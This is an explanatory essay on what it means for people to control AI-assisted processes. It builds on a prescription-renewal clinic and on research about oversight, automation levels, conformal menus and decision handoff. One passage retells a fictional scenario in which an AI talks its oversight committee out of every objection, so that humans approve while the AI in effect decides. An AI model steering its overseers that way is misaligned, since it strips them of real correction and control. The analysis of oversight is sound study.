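# What it means for a human to control an AI-assisted process

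## What is being asked when we ask who controls a process?

Human control of an AI-assisted process is the power people have over work in which a computer system carries out some of the steps. Such work can include renewing a prescription, approving a loan or merging a change into a software product. Engineers have studied the subject since at least the 1970s. Lawyers, philosophers and regulators now write about it too, often using the same words in different senses. Here, a process is a series of steps by which people and AI turn incoming cases into outcomes. A case is one item that goes through the process.

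### A clinic that renews prescriptions

Imagine a clinic that receives 1,000 requests a week from patients who want to renew a prescription. Each request is a case. An AI system takes the patient's history by text message, asking about side effects and new medicines. It checks for interactions with the patient's other drugs, looks up recent test results, and proposes to renew the prescription, change it or refuse. A physician reviews the proposal and can accept, edit or reject it. The clinic's software then sends any resulting order to the pharmacy. Over a five-day week, one physician who spent eight hours a day only on these reviews would have 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each of the day's 200 cases.

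The clinic also has a medical director, whom the patients never meet. She decides which drugs the clinic renews in this way, how old a blood test may be, which requests the AI must always refuse, and when the staff should switch the system off.

### Doing a step, having authority over it, answering for it

Performing a step, having authority over it and being accountable for it can fall to different people. The AI usually checks the test results, but one afternoon the system is down and a nurse does it by hand. The nurse has no authority over what the check consists of. The director does, and she has ruled that patients on a certain blood-pressure drug need a kidney test from the past twelve months. Only she can waive that rule. If the renewal harms the patient, the physician who signed the order is accountable.

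El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, separate the same three things. They avoid the word "delegation", which has a regulatory meaning in nursing, and instead write of "AI-enabled task allocation", which is meant to imply no transfer of authority or accountability. They point out that an AI system may complete a string of technical actions without having any authority to determine care, and that having a nurse at the end of the workflow doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the output with enough information, time or independence. The supporting evidence is thin. Of the 28 reports they reviewed, 13 described systems that met all their criteria for agentic behaviour (roughly, pursuing a goal over several actions and adapting them to what happens). Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses working live with the AI. The reviewers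 found no study that tested accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

Designers of automation have often held that a human must keep final authority, but the engineers Inagaki and Sheridan argue that this depends on the context, because people's capabilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. We therefore also have to consider ability, which *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, includes among the concepts related to control. The physician may have full authority to refuse a renewal, but if he has only two minutes and can't see the kidney test, he is poorly equipped to use it.

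### One step, or a thousand cases

A person has access to a step when they can see what it received, what it produced, and enough of the reasons for that output to judge it. To intervene is to stop, change or replace what the step produces. A person controls a step in a given case when they have both access to it and an effective power to intervene. What makes that power effective is a large, separate question.

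Control of the whole process, by contrast, is the power to set and change the distribution of tasks, the rules that apply to all cases, and the conditions for stopping. "Distribution of tasks" can mean two things, and both matter. One is the division of labour, or who does which step. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) calls this task allocation and describes three strategies for it. A designer can automate everything a machine can do, which leaves people with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. She can give each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, though this is difficult in practice. Or she can aim for the greatest economic efficiency, which requires more accurate modelling than most organisations can manage. Any of these strategies may leave no human with final control, a defect the chapter calls the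 "authority problem".

On the other reading, the distribution of tasks is the range of cases that the process handles. This includes how many of the 1,000 requests are for inhalers, how many are for opioids, and whether all of them reach the physician. A division of labour that works well for patients with stable asthma could be dangerous for patients on opioids, even though every step looks the same.

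For every request that comes in, the physician can open the case, reread the history, rerun the interaction check, change the dose and rewrite the order. But he cannot change the twelve-month rule, add a drug to the list of automatic refusals or take the opioid requests out of the queue, so later cases will go through the same rules whatever he corrects now.

The director has not opened a patient's file for months and does not know what happened to any particular patient. On Friday she shortens the limit on kidney tests from twelve months to six. On Monday the AI applies the new limit to every patient on the drug, including those whose requests nobody has read yet.

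Each of them can fairly claim to be in control, but in a different sense. This split is older than AI. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), in the programmed automation of the mid-twentieth century, engineers designed the logic offline and operators monitored the machines online. The usual vocabulary for human involvement developed mostly around the operator.

### In, on and out of the loop

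That vocabulary places the human "in", "on" or "out of" a loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that this spatial picture obscures more than it reveals, and they redefine the first two terms by what the person's action causes. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

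By this test, the clinic's physician is in the loop because no order goes out without his sign-off. He is still in the loop even if he signs all 200 of the day's cases without reading them. If the clinic changes one setting so that the software sends each order after an hour unless he stops it, he is then on the loop, though his screen may look much the same.

*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) defines the remaining position, out of the loop, as the AI running the entire process without requiring human intervention, supervision or approval. Its example is a maintenance service in which sensors pick up unusual vibration in a machine, software predicts a failure, and the system dispatches a technician. Even here, somebody presumably chose which machines to monitor and how much vibration counts as unusual.

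Baum and Laux's on-the-loop position includes the medical director. They divide the position into three forms by timing. In the synchronous form, a person can correct an output before it takes effect. In the asynchronous form, a person reviews logs afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. In the anticipatory form, a person sets limits and permissions before the system operates. Baum and Laux regard this last form as a different kind of control, because it concerns which decisions are permissible and not the individual decision. They require that the person be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, since a choice that nobody can revisit counts as ordinary design. The director, who can change the kidney-test rule any Friday, meets this condition.

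Most uses of the vocabulary are narrower. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) observes that current approaches deal with immediate interactions between individual humans and AI systems, and argues for extending the loop to requirements, design, deployment and governance. Under the narrower usage, a clinic could truthfully report that it keeps a human in the loop without saying who writes the rules.

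The labels also depend on which process is in question, so "Is there a human in the loop?" can be answered only after someone specifies the decision. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, the same person is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and an anticipatory controller of braking.

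### The ten levels of automation

An older approach ranks systems by how much the computer does. Its ten-level scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table paraphrases the levels as Hornbæk and colleagues list them, with an invented version of the renewal clinic for each.

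| Level | What the computer does | In the renewal clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The physician works from the request and the chart |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Software lists every possible drug and dose |
| 3 | Narrows the options | Software lists the two or three most suitable |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software proposes renewal at the current dose |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The order goes out when the physician signs |
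| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The order goes out after an hour unless he stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The order goes out and he gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts and informs the human on request | He can look the order up |
| 9 | Acts and informs the human if it decides to | Software selects which orders he hears about |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The physician has no part in it |

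The scale works well for describing a single decision, but the clinic's process contains several. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level. In the clinic, an average of these levels would not describe any of the functions accurately. The AI takes the history and checks the interactions with nobody watching, so those functions are high on the scale, while sending the order is at level 5.

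Baum and Laux point out that moving from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, from gate to switch, though the scale treats it as one more increment. At level 5 the process goes ahead only if the human acts, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human steps in.

The omission of the rule-maker is more serious for the question of who controls the process. Two clinics can both be rated level 5, with physicians signing identical orders on identical screens, even though only one clinic could change how it treats next week's patients. At that clinic, the medical director wrote the rules that the AI applies. At the other, the rules came with the software and nobody there can alter them.

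Earlier writers also complained that thinking in levels neglects lost awareness of the situation, changes of context, and trust. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace most of these complaints to the assumption of a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with the human either inside or outside it. The strategist John Boyd, who devised the loop, placed nearly all of its complexity in orienting, or making sense of the situation, but the levels deal mainly with deciding and acting. A physician could retain control of both and still not notice that the clinic had begun to take on much sicker patients.

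### Control, oversight and where the system ends

Manheim and Homewood propose definitions for "control" and "oversight", which laws and standards use loosely. They define control as operational measures, technical or managerial, that act before or during operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and mainly involves detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. They call the two together "supervision". They draw partly on research about company boards, which describes control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight as monitoring what others do.

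On this account, a dose ceiling in the clinic's software is control, and so is the physician's review, because it comes before the order goes out. The director's reading of last month's renewals is oversight. Her rules are harder to classify. The twelve-month limit is control because it acts before operation and prevents failures, but the decision that the clinic will handle opioids at all looks like policy and so falls under oversight. Manheim and Homewood's distinction therefore separates two decisions that are both part of the director's power over the whole process. It is a good guide to when a safeguard acts, but a poor guide to who holds that power.

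Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) counts real-time monitoring and steering as oversight, along with auditing after the fact. Baum and Laux treat human oversight as an on-the-loop role for someone who is prepared and in a position to monitor a system and intervene. Manheim and Homewood themselves allow for "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong. So being told that a process is "under human oversight" tells us little unless the speaker explains which of these they mean.

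Whether a person controls a process or oversees it depends on where the system ends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector who rejects faulty products. A manager can describe this same arrangement in two ways. If she treats the line and the inspector as separate systems, the inspector oversees a process that has already finished. If she treats them as a single system with a human in the loop, the inspector is part of its control. Manheim and Homewood hold that the choice belongs to management and can affect how people run the system in practice.

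The physician is in the inspector's position. He oversees the system from outside if it is only the AI, whose work ends with the proposal, but his review is a step within the system if it extends to the pharmacy. Both boundaries leave out the director, who is included only when the process covers the revision of its own rules. A boundary that includes her might also have to include the company that supplies the AI, because an update from that company could change the proposals in all 1,000 cases overnight without anyone at the clinic changing a setting.

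## What gives a person control of a single step?

To control a step, a person needs access to it and an effective power to intervene. Two papers help explain what makes that power effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what has to be true of the person and their situation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines the machine's design and whether anything the person tells it can change the result.

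### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how well it achieves its main aim, which they take to be reducing risk. To reliably avert a harm, a person needs causal power, meaning that some available action would avert it; epistemic access, meaning that they know about the danger and the action; self-control, meaning that they are able to go through with the action; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four conditions.

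*Causal power* is the ability to make a sufficient causal difference to the relevant part of the world, which may be the system, its output or the harm itself. Suppose the physician at the renewal clinic spots a dangerous dose, is wide awake, wants to prevent the order and presses "stop", but nobody connected the button to the software that sends orders. He lacks only causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such a button a "pseudo-option", and distinguish it from an option that is real but unattractive, such as halting an entire production line. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

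*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. The person needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. Otherwise they may have a working button and not know when to press it. If the screen leaves out the date of the patient's last kidney test, which was three years ago, the physician may approve the renewal even though his buttons work and he is alert and conscientious. He doesn't need complete knowledge or an understanding of how the AI works inside, as long as he knows enough to prevent the harm.

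*Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. This overseer may have clear monitors and a working stop control, and want to prevent accidents, but still fail to act. Severe sleep deprivation could have the same effect. Quick reactions are compatible with self-control. Sterz and colleagues regard it as a real decision when a worker slams the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure someone.

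*Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risks while giving due weight to other interests. Without them, a person may not make the effort or may use the position to do harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites the results when people of colour rank highly. He has causal power, knowledge and self-control, so he fully controls the step in the ordinary sense. A person therefore needs only the other three conditions to have control, and fitting intentions affect how well they use it.

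A single feature of the job can affect several conditions. If the physician is rushed, he may not have time to read the chart, and if he has only a moment to override the proposal, he may lose his causal power as well. Having to explain every override in writing could make him more attentive, but it could also lead him to accept a bad proposal because he can't easily justify changing it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call a person effective if he is effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough.

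### Questions that can change the result

Chiodo and colleagues borrow a model from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that pauses at certain points to question an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with the answer it gets. In their version, the oracle is a human. They also count the human's uninvited interventions as answers, because the computation is the same whatever prompted the input.

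A question is "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Suppose a program has to work out a whole number, *n*, which is the sum of two unknown whole numbers, *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. Whatever the answer, *n* could still be any whole number, so the question isn't real. It then asks whether *k* is even, which is a real question because the two answers together settle whether *n* is odd or even. If the program had never asked about *m*, the question about *k* wouldn't have been real either. In the same way, whether the physician answers a real question when he confirms a patient's weight depends on whether the software uses the weight later, and nobody can tell that from the screen alone.

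The human can also call an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output. Chiodo and colleagues do not count this as a different output, so a question is not real if the only possible replies are "continue" and "stop". They define three arrangements and illustrate each with route-planning software for drivers.

In *trivial monitoring*, the machine may consult the human but asks no real questions. The driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the software presents one route, which she can take or ignore.

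In an *endpoint action*, the machine gives a person exactly one real choice, and the option they choose is the output. For example, navigation software offers a driver several routes, with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver chooses one.

In an *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real question, and the number may not be limited in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The software asks when she is travelling, computes, asks when she needs to arrive, computes again, then asks what she is bringing and who is coming with her. It can't ask everything at the start, because her earlier answers may determine the later questions. The result might be a driving route, or a suggestion to take the train, travel closer to the sibling's birthday, or stay at home because of the weather.

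Chiodo and colleagues point out that a program with a predetermined, finite set of questions is equivalent to one that asks the human all of them as a single big question, so a long questionnaire adds less than it might seem to. The full strength of involved interaction comes from questions that depend on earlier answers.

### One physician, three screens

The screen at the renewal clinic could come in three versions. The first, an example of trivial monitoring, shows one proposed order and two buttons, "send" and "stop". If the physician presses "stop", the software abandons the request and produces nothing.

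The second screen offers renewal at the current dose, renewal at a lower dose, and refusal with an appointment at the clinic. The software carries out whichever he chooses, so his choice is an endpoint action. Writing his own order in a text box would also be an endpoint action, and would give him a much wider range of answers.

An involved interaction starts on the third screen, where the software reports that the patient has felt dizzy and asks the physician whether this matters. If he says it does, the software looks up recent blood-pressure readings and asks whether he would rather lower the dose or change the drug. If he chooses to change the drug, it checks the alternatives for drug interactions and asks about those.

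On all of these screens, no order goes out without him, so he is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test. Chiodo and colleagues' distinction also takes into account how much his answers can affect the order. That distinction depends on details he may never see. If "stop" on the first screen made the software send the patient a refusal, the refusal would be an output, and the same two buttons would give him a real choice.

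Like the loop test, the arrangement does not tell us whether he reads a case before he answers.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

The physician's control over a wrong proposal can fail at several points. An example with invented figures shows how these failures combine. The AI makes 100 wrong proposals. The physician notices 60% of them and acts on 90% of those he notices, and the system carries out 93% of his actions.

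| Stage | Rate | Wrong proposals that remain on course for correction | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physician notices the error | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| He acts on it | 90% | 54 | 6 |
| The system carries out his action | 93% | about 50 | about 4 |

The product of the three rates is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.93, or about 0.50. About half of the errors get past him, even though he acts on almost everything he notices and his actions almost always take effect.

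The stages correspond roughly to the four conditions. Noticing depends mainly on epistemic access, and on having enough self-control to keep paying attention. Acting depends on self-control and intentions, and the last stage depends on causal power. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

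In this example, even if the clinic spent a lot to make the software carry out all his actions, he would correct only 54 errors, up from 50. If the clinic instead improved the screen so that he noticed 80% of errors, he would correct about 67.

The 60% is an average, and the rate could differ between kinds of error. Suppose that two-thirds of the errors are wrong doses, of which he notices 90%, and one-third are renewals that should have waited for an overdue kidney test, which his screen doesn't show. He would still notice 60% of errors overall, but he would correct about 75% of the wrong doses and none of the renewals that needed a test. It would be misleading to say that he half-controls the step, because he has good control over one kind of error and none over the other.

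The rates also depend on each other. If he learns that some of his changes never reach the pharmacy, he might check that each one has gone through, or he might stop making them.

### Do more questions give more control?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that the arrangements that rely most on human input have the greatest potential for safety and reliability. With more real questions, the person has more influence on the result and more opportunities to bring in their own values and catch a problem before the final output. The machine also has to put more of its intermediate steps into terms a human can understand. And a series of questions can break a vast number of options into manageable choices. Twenty yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining options, can pick out one option from 1,048,576, which is more than anyone could read through.

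In their mathematical argument, Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as a fixed function and ask how many problems a machine could solve with that human's help. It could solve more with involved interaction than with an endpoint action. "Fixed" means that the developer has little or no influence over the human's answers and must design around them. Chiodo and colleagues expressly allow that the person may learn, change their mind or be exhausted. The model can represent tiredness by treating the time of day as part of the question. However, the comparison between the two arrangements covers only what the answers make possible, and does not consider whether the answers get worse as their number rises.

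The physician at the clinic might well correct fewer wrong proposals with the new screen. If the software asks six questions per case, he has 24 seconds for each question, since he has 144 seconds per case. Suppose he hurries, and his rate of noticing errors drops from 60% to 40%. If the other two rates stay the same, he now corrects about 33 of the 100 wrong proposals instead of 50, even though his new screen would rank higher under the formal account.

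Chiodo and colleagues accept much of this when they discuss how such arrangements fail. They list fatigue, stress and accumulated bias among the dangers of involved interaction, and warn that many small exchanges may not change the output much. Their claim holds up if it means that involved interaction can give people more control, but it doesn't establish that people who answer more questions have more control in practice.

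In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later considered inefficient. Some reported being frustrated, bored or tired. Participants also discussed choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, which suggests that tedious work can weaken fitting intentions as well as attention. When participants designed their own screens in four groups, two groups decided against an accept-or-reject decision for every test and included only a button to finish the task. This was a small study of people's experiences and ideas, and it doesn't show whether people using the new designs would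 have caught more errors.

With agentic AI, there are even more possible questions. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviewed each action as it happened, she would lose the efficiency that led her to delegate the work. They add that attention drifts during long monitoring and that anomalies become familiar. They propose that she put more effort into setting rules beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards, which would give her power over more than a single step.

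Too few questions can also be dangerous. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues classify the accident as a failure of trivial monitoring. The driver was supposed to take over if anything went wrong but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before it. By then the driver had been looking down for almost six seconds. A task that required real answers might have kept the driver's attention on the road. Control of a step could therefore increase with the first few questions and decrease after that, though one crash and one set of workshops aren't enough to determine where the decrease begins.

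The crash also exposes a weakness in how the formal account treats stopping. Braking in time might have been enough, without any influence over the car's route or reasoning. Yet under this account, the power only to stop a machine counts as trivial, however many lives it could save. Sterz and colleagues, by contrast, allow that a stop button may be all the causal power that someone working with a factory robot needs. Chiodo and colleagues do acknowledge, in a note, that a human who can only stop a machine may play a crucial part in safety.

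A real question guarantees only that the answer makes a difference. A program that did the opposite of every answer would still be asking real questions. Chiodo and colleagues condemn such a design as immoral, but their definition doesn't exclude it. To control a step, the physician has to be able to predict roughly what his answer will do, which is part of epistemic access.

### Less risk without more control

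Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces risk, so their account is an imperfect guide to control when control and risk reduction conflict.

Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 1,000 weekly proposals are wrong. The physician corrects 25 of them but introduces errors into 38 (4%) of the 950 good ones. The clinic then sends out 63 wrong orders instead of the 50 it would have sent without him. He has plenty of control over the step, but he makes patients less safe by using it.

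Gaube and colleagues account for this danger. They too assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but the most demanding form of oversight, which they call synergy, requires the person to intervene on wrong outputs and trust the AI where it works well. Oversight then reduces the risks from both human intervention and the AI. This is a better measure of safety. But if harm is all that matters, a clinic with a physician like this one should take away his power to change the orders.

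Whether that would be a loss depends on what else people want from control. Sterz and colleagues say one could judge oversight by other aims, including accountability and human autonomy, and that at first sight they see no inherent conflict between these aims and their proposal. At this clinic there would be a conflict, because the measure that protects patients best would leave the physician with no say.

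Some choices don't affect risk. Two blood-pressure drugs might be equally safe for a patient, but one requires one pill a day and the other requires two, and the patient would much rather take one. If the software picks the drug and the physician can't change it, the patient faces no extra risk, but neither the physician nor the patient has any control over the choice.

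## Does being able to change every step amount to controlling the process?

There is a simple argument that someone who can change every step controls the process. An outcome results from the steps that lead to it, so whoever can change any step can change any outcome. At the renewal clinic, no order goes out until the physician signs it, and he can rewrite anything the AI has done up to that point. He could therefore have changed the outcome of any of the week's 1,000 requests. The medical director never opens a file, so if one of the two controls the process, it would seem to be the physician.

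The argument holds for any single request, but not for all of them together. A shopper with £20 can buy any book on a shelf where each one costs £20, but she can't buy them all. Similarly, the physician has enough attention for any one request, but not for all of them.

### Thirty-six seconds per request

Suppose the clinic gives him ten hours a week for reviews instead of forty. He then has 36 seconds for each of the week's 1,000 requests. If the AI wrongly proposes a renewal in 2% of requests, it makes 20 such errors a week. If he catches half of them, 10 wrong renewals a week, or 520 a year, still reach the pharmacy, even though he could have changed every one.

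He could instead spend the ten hours checking fewer requests carefully. If a careful check takes six minutes and finds every error, he has time for 100 requests. If he chose them at random, he would expect to find 2 of the 20 errors, and the other 18 would go out unread. Skimming everything is therefore better than reading a tenth of it closely, unless he can tell which tenth to read. A rule that sent him only the riskiest requests might make that possible, but he doesn't write the clinic's rules. Checking all 1,000 carefully would take 100 hours, and he doesn't decide how many hours the clinic pays for either.

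The errors the physician misses may also share a cause. Suppose 7 of the 10 involve patients who see a second doctor elsewhere, whose prescriptions are missing from the clinic's records. He could correct any of these errors if he knew about the missing prescriptions, but he has little chance of noticing the gap because he reviews the cases one at a time, among hundreds that look much the same. Someone who compared the week's errors side by side might notice it and have the AI ask every patient about other doctors.

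### Choosing from what the AI proposes

Even with more time, the physician would still be limited by earlier steps, which shape what can be decided at the last one. This point comes from *Does the human still make the decision?*, a blog post by benjosaur, who works on AI projects in government. The post's main example is the public consultation, in which a government asks for views on a policy and may receive a very large number of replies. Officials are interested in having AI label the replies by theme. But deciding what someone's main point is takes judgement and loses information, and the themes then limit which policies seem reasonable to the person who makes the final choice.

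In a hypothetical case, a council asks about closing a street to cars and gets 8,000 replies. The AI that summarises them files 300 under "parking", though these come from disabled residents who need to be dropped off at their doors. Officials draft three options for parking, and a councillor picks one. She can open any reply, change its label or ask for a fourth option, but nothing in the summary gives her a reason to.

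benjosaur accepts that automating a step costs people nothing if the step involves no judgement, such as forwarding a report to a fixed address. The post also concedes that a different final policy wouldn't prove that people had lost any power, since different officials reach different conclusions anyway. The more precise claim is that the spread of outcomes would change. This is an argument, with no data from a real consultation behind it.

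Sometimes the last person in a process cannot correct mistakes made at an earlier step. In an experiment in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026), an algorithm marked findings as present or absent, and a physician could review only those it had marked present. The designers could make the algorithm miss fewer findings by having it mark more as present, but this also produced more false alarms. The physician still could not correct any findings it missed. The councillor, unlike the physician, can change every step, which makes hers the harder case for the original argument.

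Some evidence on how people and AI share such choices comes from *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that built the language model of the same name. The team analysed 769 task records from 56 project participants, and recorded separately who proposed an option and who selected it. For methods and parameters, the most common pattern was "AI proposes, human selects", at 55.4% of decisions. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions, including those where they had proposed the option themselves, and AI made it in 9.2%.

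Counting only final choices can overstate how much control the researchers had, because these percentages treat approving the only method offered the same as choosing between five. The percentages also come from the participants' own accounts of who did what, and people may well remember a choice as theirs when they only went along with it. The participants were describing their own project, and the team had an interest in how useful its model appeared.

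The same survey gives some support to the other side. Humans made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, and agents proposed the option in only 16.9% of them. Guo and colleagues add that most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already fixed.

Each choice also came to cover more work during the study, which followed 22 participants from 7 August to 4 September 2026. The median number of actions agents took per prompt rose from 11.0 at the start to 28.5 by the end. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents now do too much work per decision for one person to check it all in detail. Many researchers ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long runs wouldn't stall.

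### When a shorter menu helps

People do not always decide worse when a machine has narrowed their options. Some of the best evidence for this comes from conformal prediction, a method that produces a list of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the list includes the right one.

The clinic's staff could take 99 past requests for which they know the right decision and record the probability that the software gave to that decision in each. They would use the lowest of these probabilities as a cut-off. For a new request, the menu would list every decision whose probability is at or above the cut-off. If the new request comes from the same population as the old ones, the probability of its right decision is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 probabilities. The right decision therefore has only a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest probability and being left off the menu.

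Suppose the cut-off is 4%. For one patient, the software gives 80% to renewing, 15% to lowering the dose, 3% to changing the drug and 2% to refusing, so the menu lists only the first two. For a harder case, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, it lists all four. The physician can therefore infer something about how uncertain the software is from the length of the menu.

Conformal menus seem to help people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with these menus than with fixed-length menus that had the same guarantee.

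*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the menu a classifier gives them. In the study, 2,751 participants labeled noisy pictures from 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. A strict version of the system required participants to pick from the menu, while a lenient version also let them choose "Other" and give a different label. People did consistently better under the strict version across the range of settings that worked reasonably well. Being able to go outside the menu helps only if people can judge well when to do it, and the strict version doesn't depend on that judgment.

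A similar idea worked for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they chose which burning patch of forest to put out next. An AI scored the possible moves, and the system removed the low-scoring ones. The remaining choices were not conformal sets and carried no such guarantee. With the best setting, players scored about 30% better than people playing alone and about 2% better than the AI alone.

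These results come from picture labelling and a toy game, and the participants were not specialists making professional decisions. In medicine, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that across four cancer classification tasks, the conformal menu still included the right answer 79.7% of the time when the model's single best guess was wrong. In one breast cancer case, the three answers on the menu disagreed about a protein that affects treatment, which signalled a need for further tests. The 79.7% figure measures how often a physician would have had the right answer available, not how often a physician would have picked it.

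The method itself also warrants caution. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the best way to use such a menu is not well defined. A physician who sees two decisions listed without their probabilities can't tell whether the software rated them equally. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, because it holds for a calibration set of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on calibration sets that are too small. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. With only 99 past requests, there is about a 5% chance (0.97^99) that the clinic has drawn a set whose menus will omit the right decision in more than 3% of cases.

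A person who must choose from a menu can't be right if the menu omits the right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, estimated how often this would harm decisions by causing errors from people who would have been right on their own. In their picture-labelling data, every system that narrowed the options did some of this harm, and the most accurate systems did so in more than 1% of cases. A designer who wants to reduce this harm may have to accept lower overall accuracy.

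A narrowed menu can therefore improve decisions, which weakens any objection based on their quality. But it doesn't support the argument that controlling every step amounts to controlling the process. In both studies that restricted people's choices, people did better when they had less power over the step, and the researchers decided how much power they had by setting the length of the menus. At the clinic, someone other than the physician would have to choose between a 99% and a 95% guarantee, and between a strict menu and a lenient one. Those choices would affect all 1,000 requests.

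### Approval that never changes the outcome

A person may have enough time and a full range of options and still never change anything. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted online for discussion, uses an extreme example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the development of superintelligence. In July 2028, Safer-4, an AI system built to obey a human Oversight Committee, negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect. The committee raises no objections. Whenever it objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why it was wrong, and the members changed their minds and approved.

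The draft calls this a "decision-handoff", in which AI systems make the decisions in practice even if a human is technically in the loop. It distinguishes this from a "trust-handoff", in which people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. A decision-handoff can happen even if the AI would never overrule the humans. The draft compares it to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind.

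This test is useful, but it can miss some of the king's influence. Suppose the vizier wants a war against the king's cousin but doesn't propose it because he knows the king would never allow it. The king still approves everything he is asked to approve, but his veto has prevented a war without being used. An unused power can therefore amount to real control, and a record of constant agreement isn't enough to rule that out.

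When someone has the power to change every step but never uses it, the reason matters. Two physicians might each sign 1,000 proposals in a week and change none. The first has the full chart and enough time, and would stop a bad proposal, but there are none. The second sees only the name of the drug and a green tick, so he can't judge the proposals and would sign whatever appeared. Their records are identical, but only the first physician controls the steps he approves.

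A long run of unchanged approvals can help show whether a reviewer is catching the AI's errors, provided that someone knows how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 2% of requests and a physician catches half of the errors, he should make about 10 corrections in 1,000 requests. The chance that he would make none is about 1 in 23,000, so 1,000 requests without a correction would be strong evidence that he isn't catching half. If the AI is wrong only once in 100,000 requests, even an excellent reviewer will usually have nothing to correct in 1,000, so the lack of corrections is almost no evidence of how well he is reviewing.

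A high acceptance rate can also understate how much people influence an AI's work. In the Atria Dawn survey, participants rejected the main AI output outright in only 1.0% of the 627 tasks. Yet 56.5% of the 627 tasks involved substantive revisions, and in three-quarters of these the AI made the changes after human feedback. Guo and colleagues nevertheless worry that people might eventually become reviewers who can only say "yes", because what they ask for is limited by what they know.

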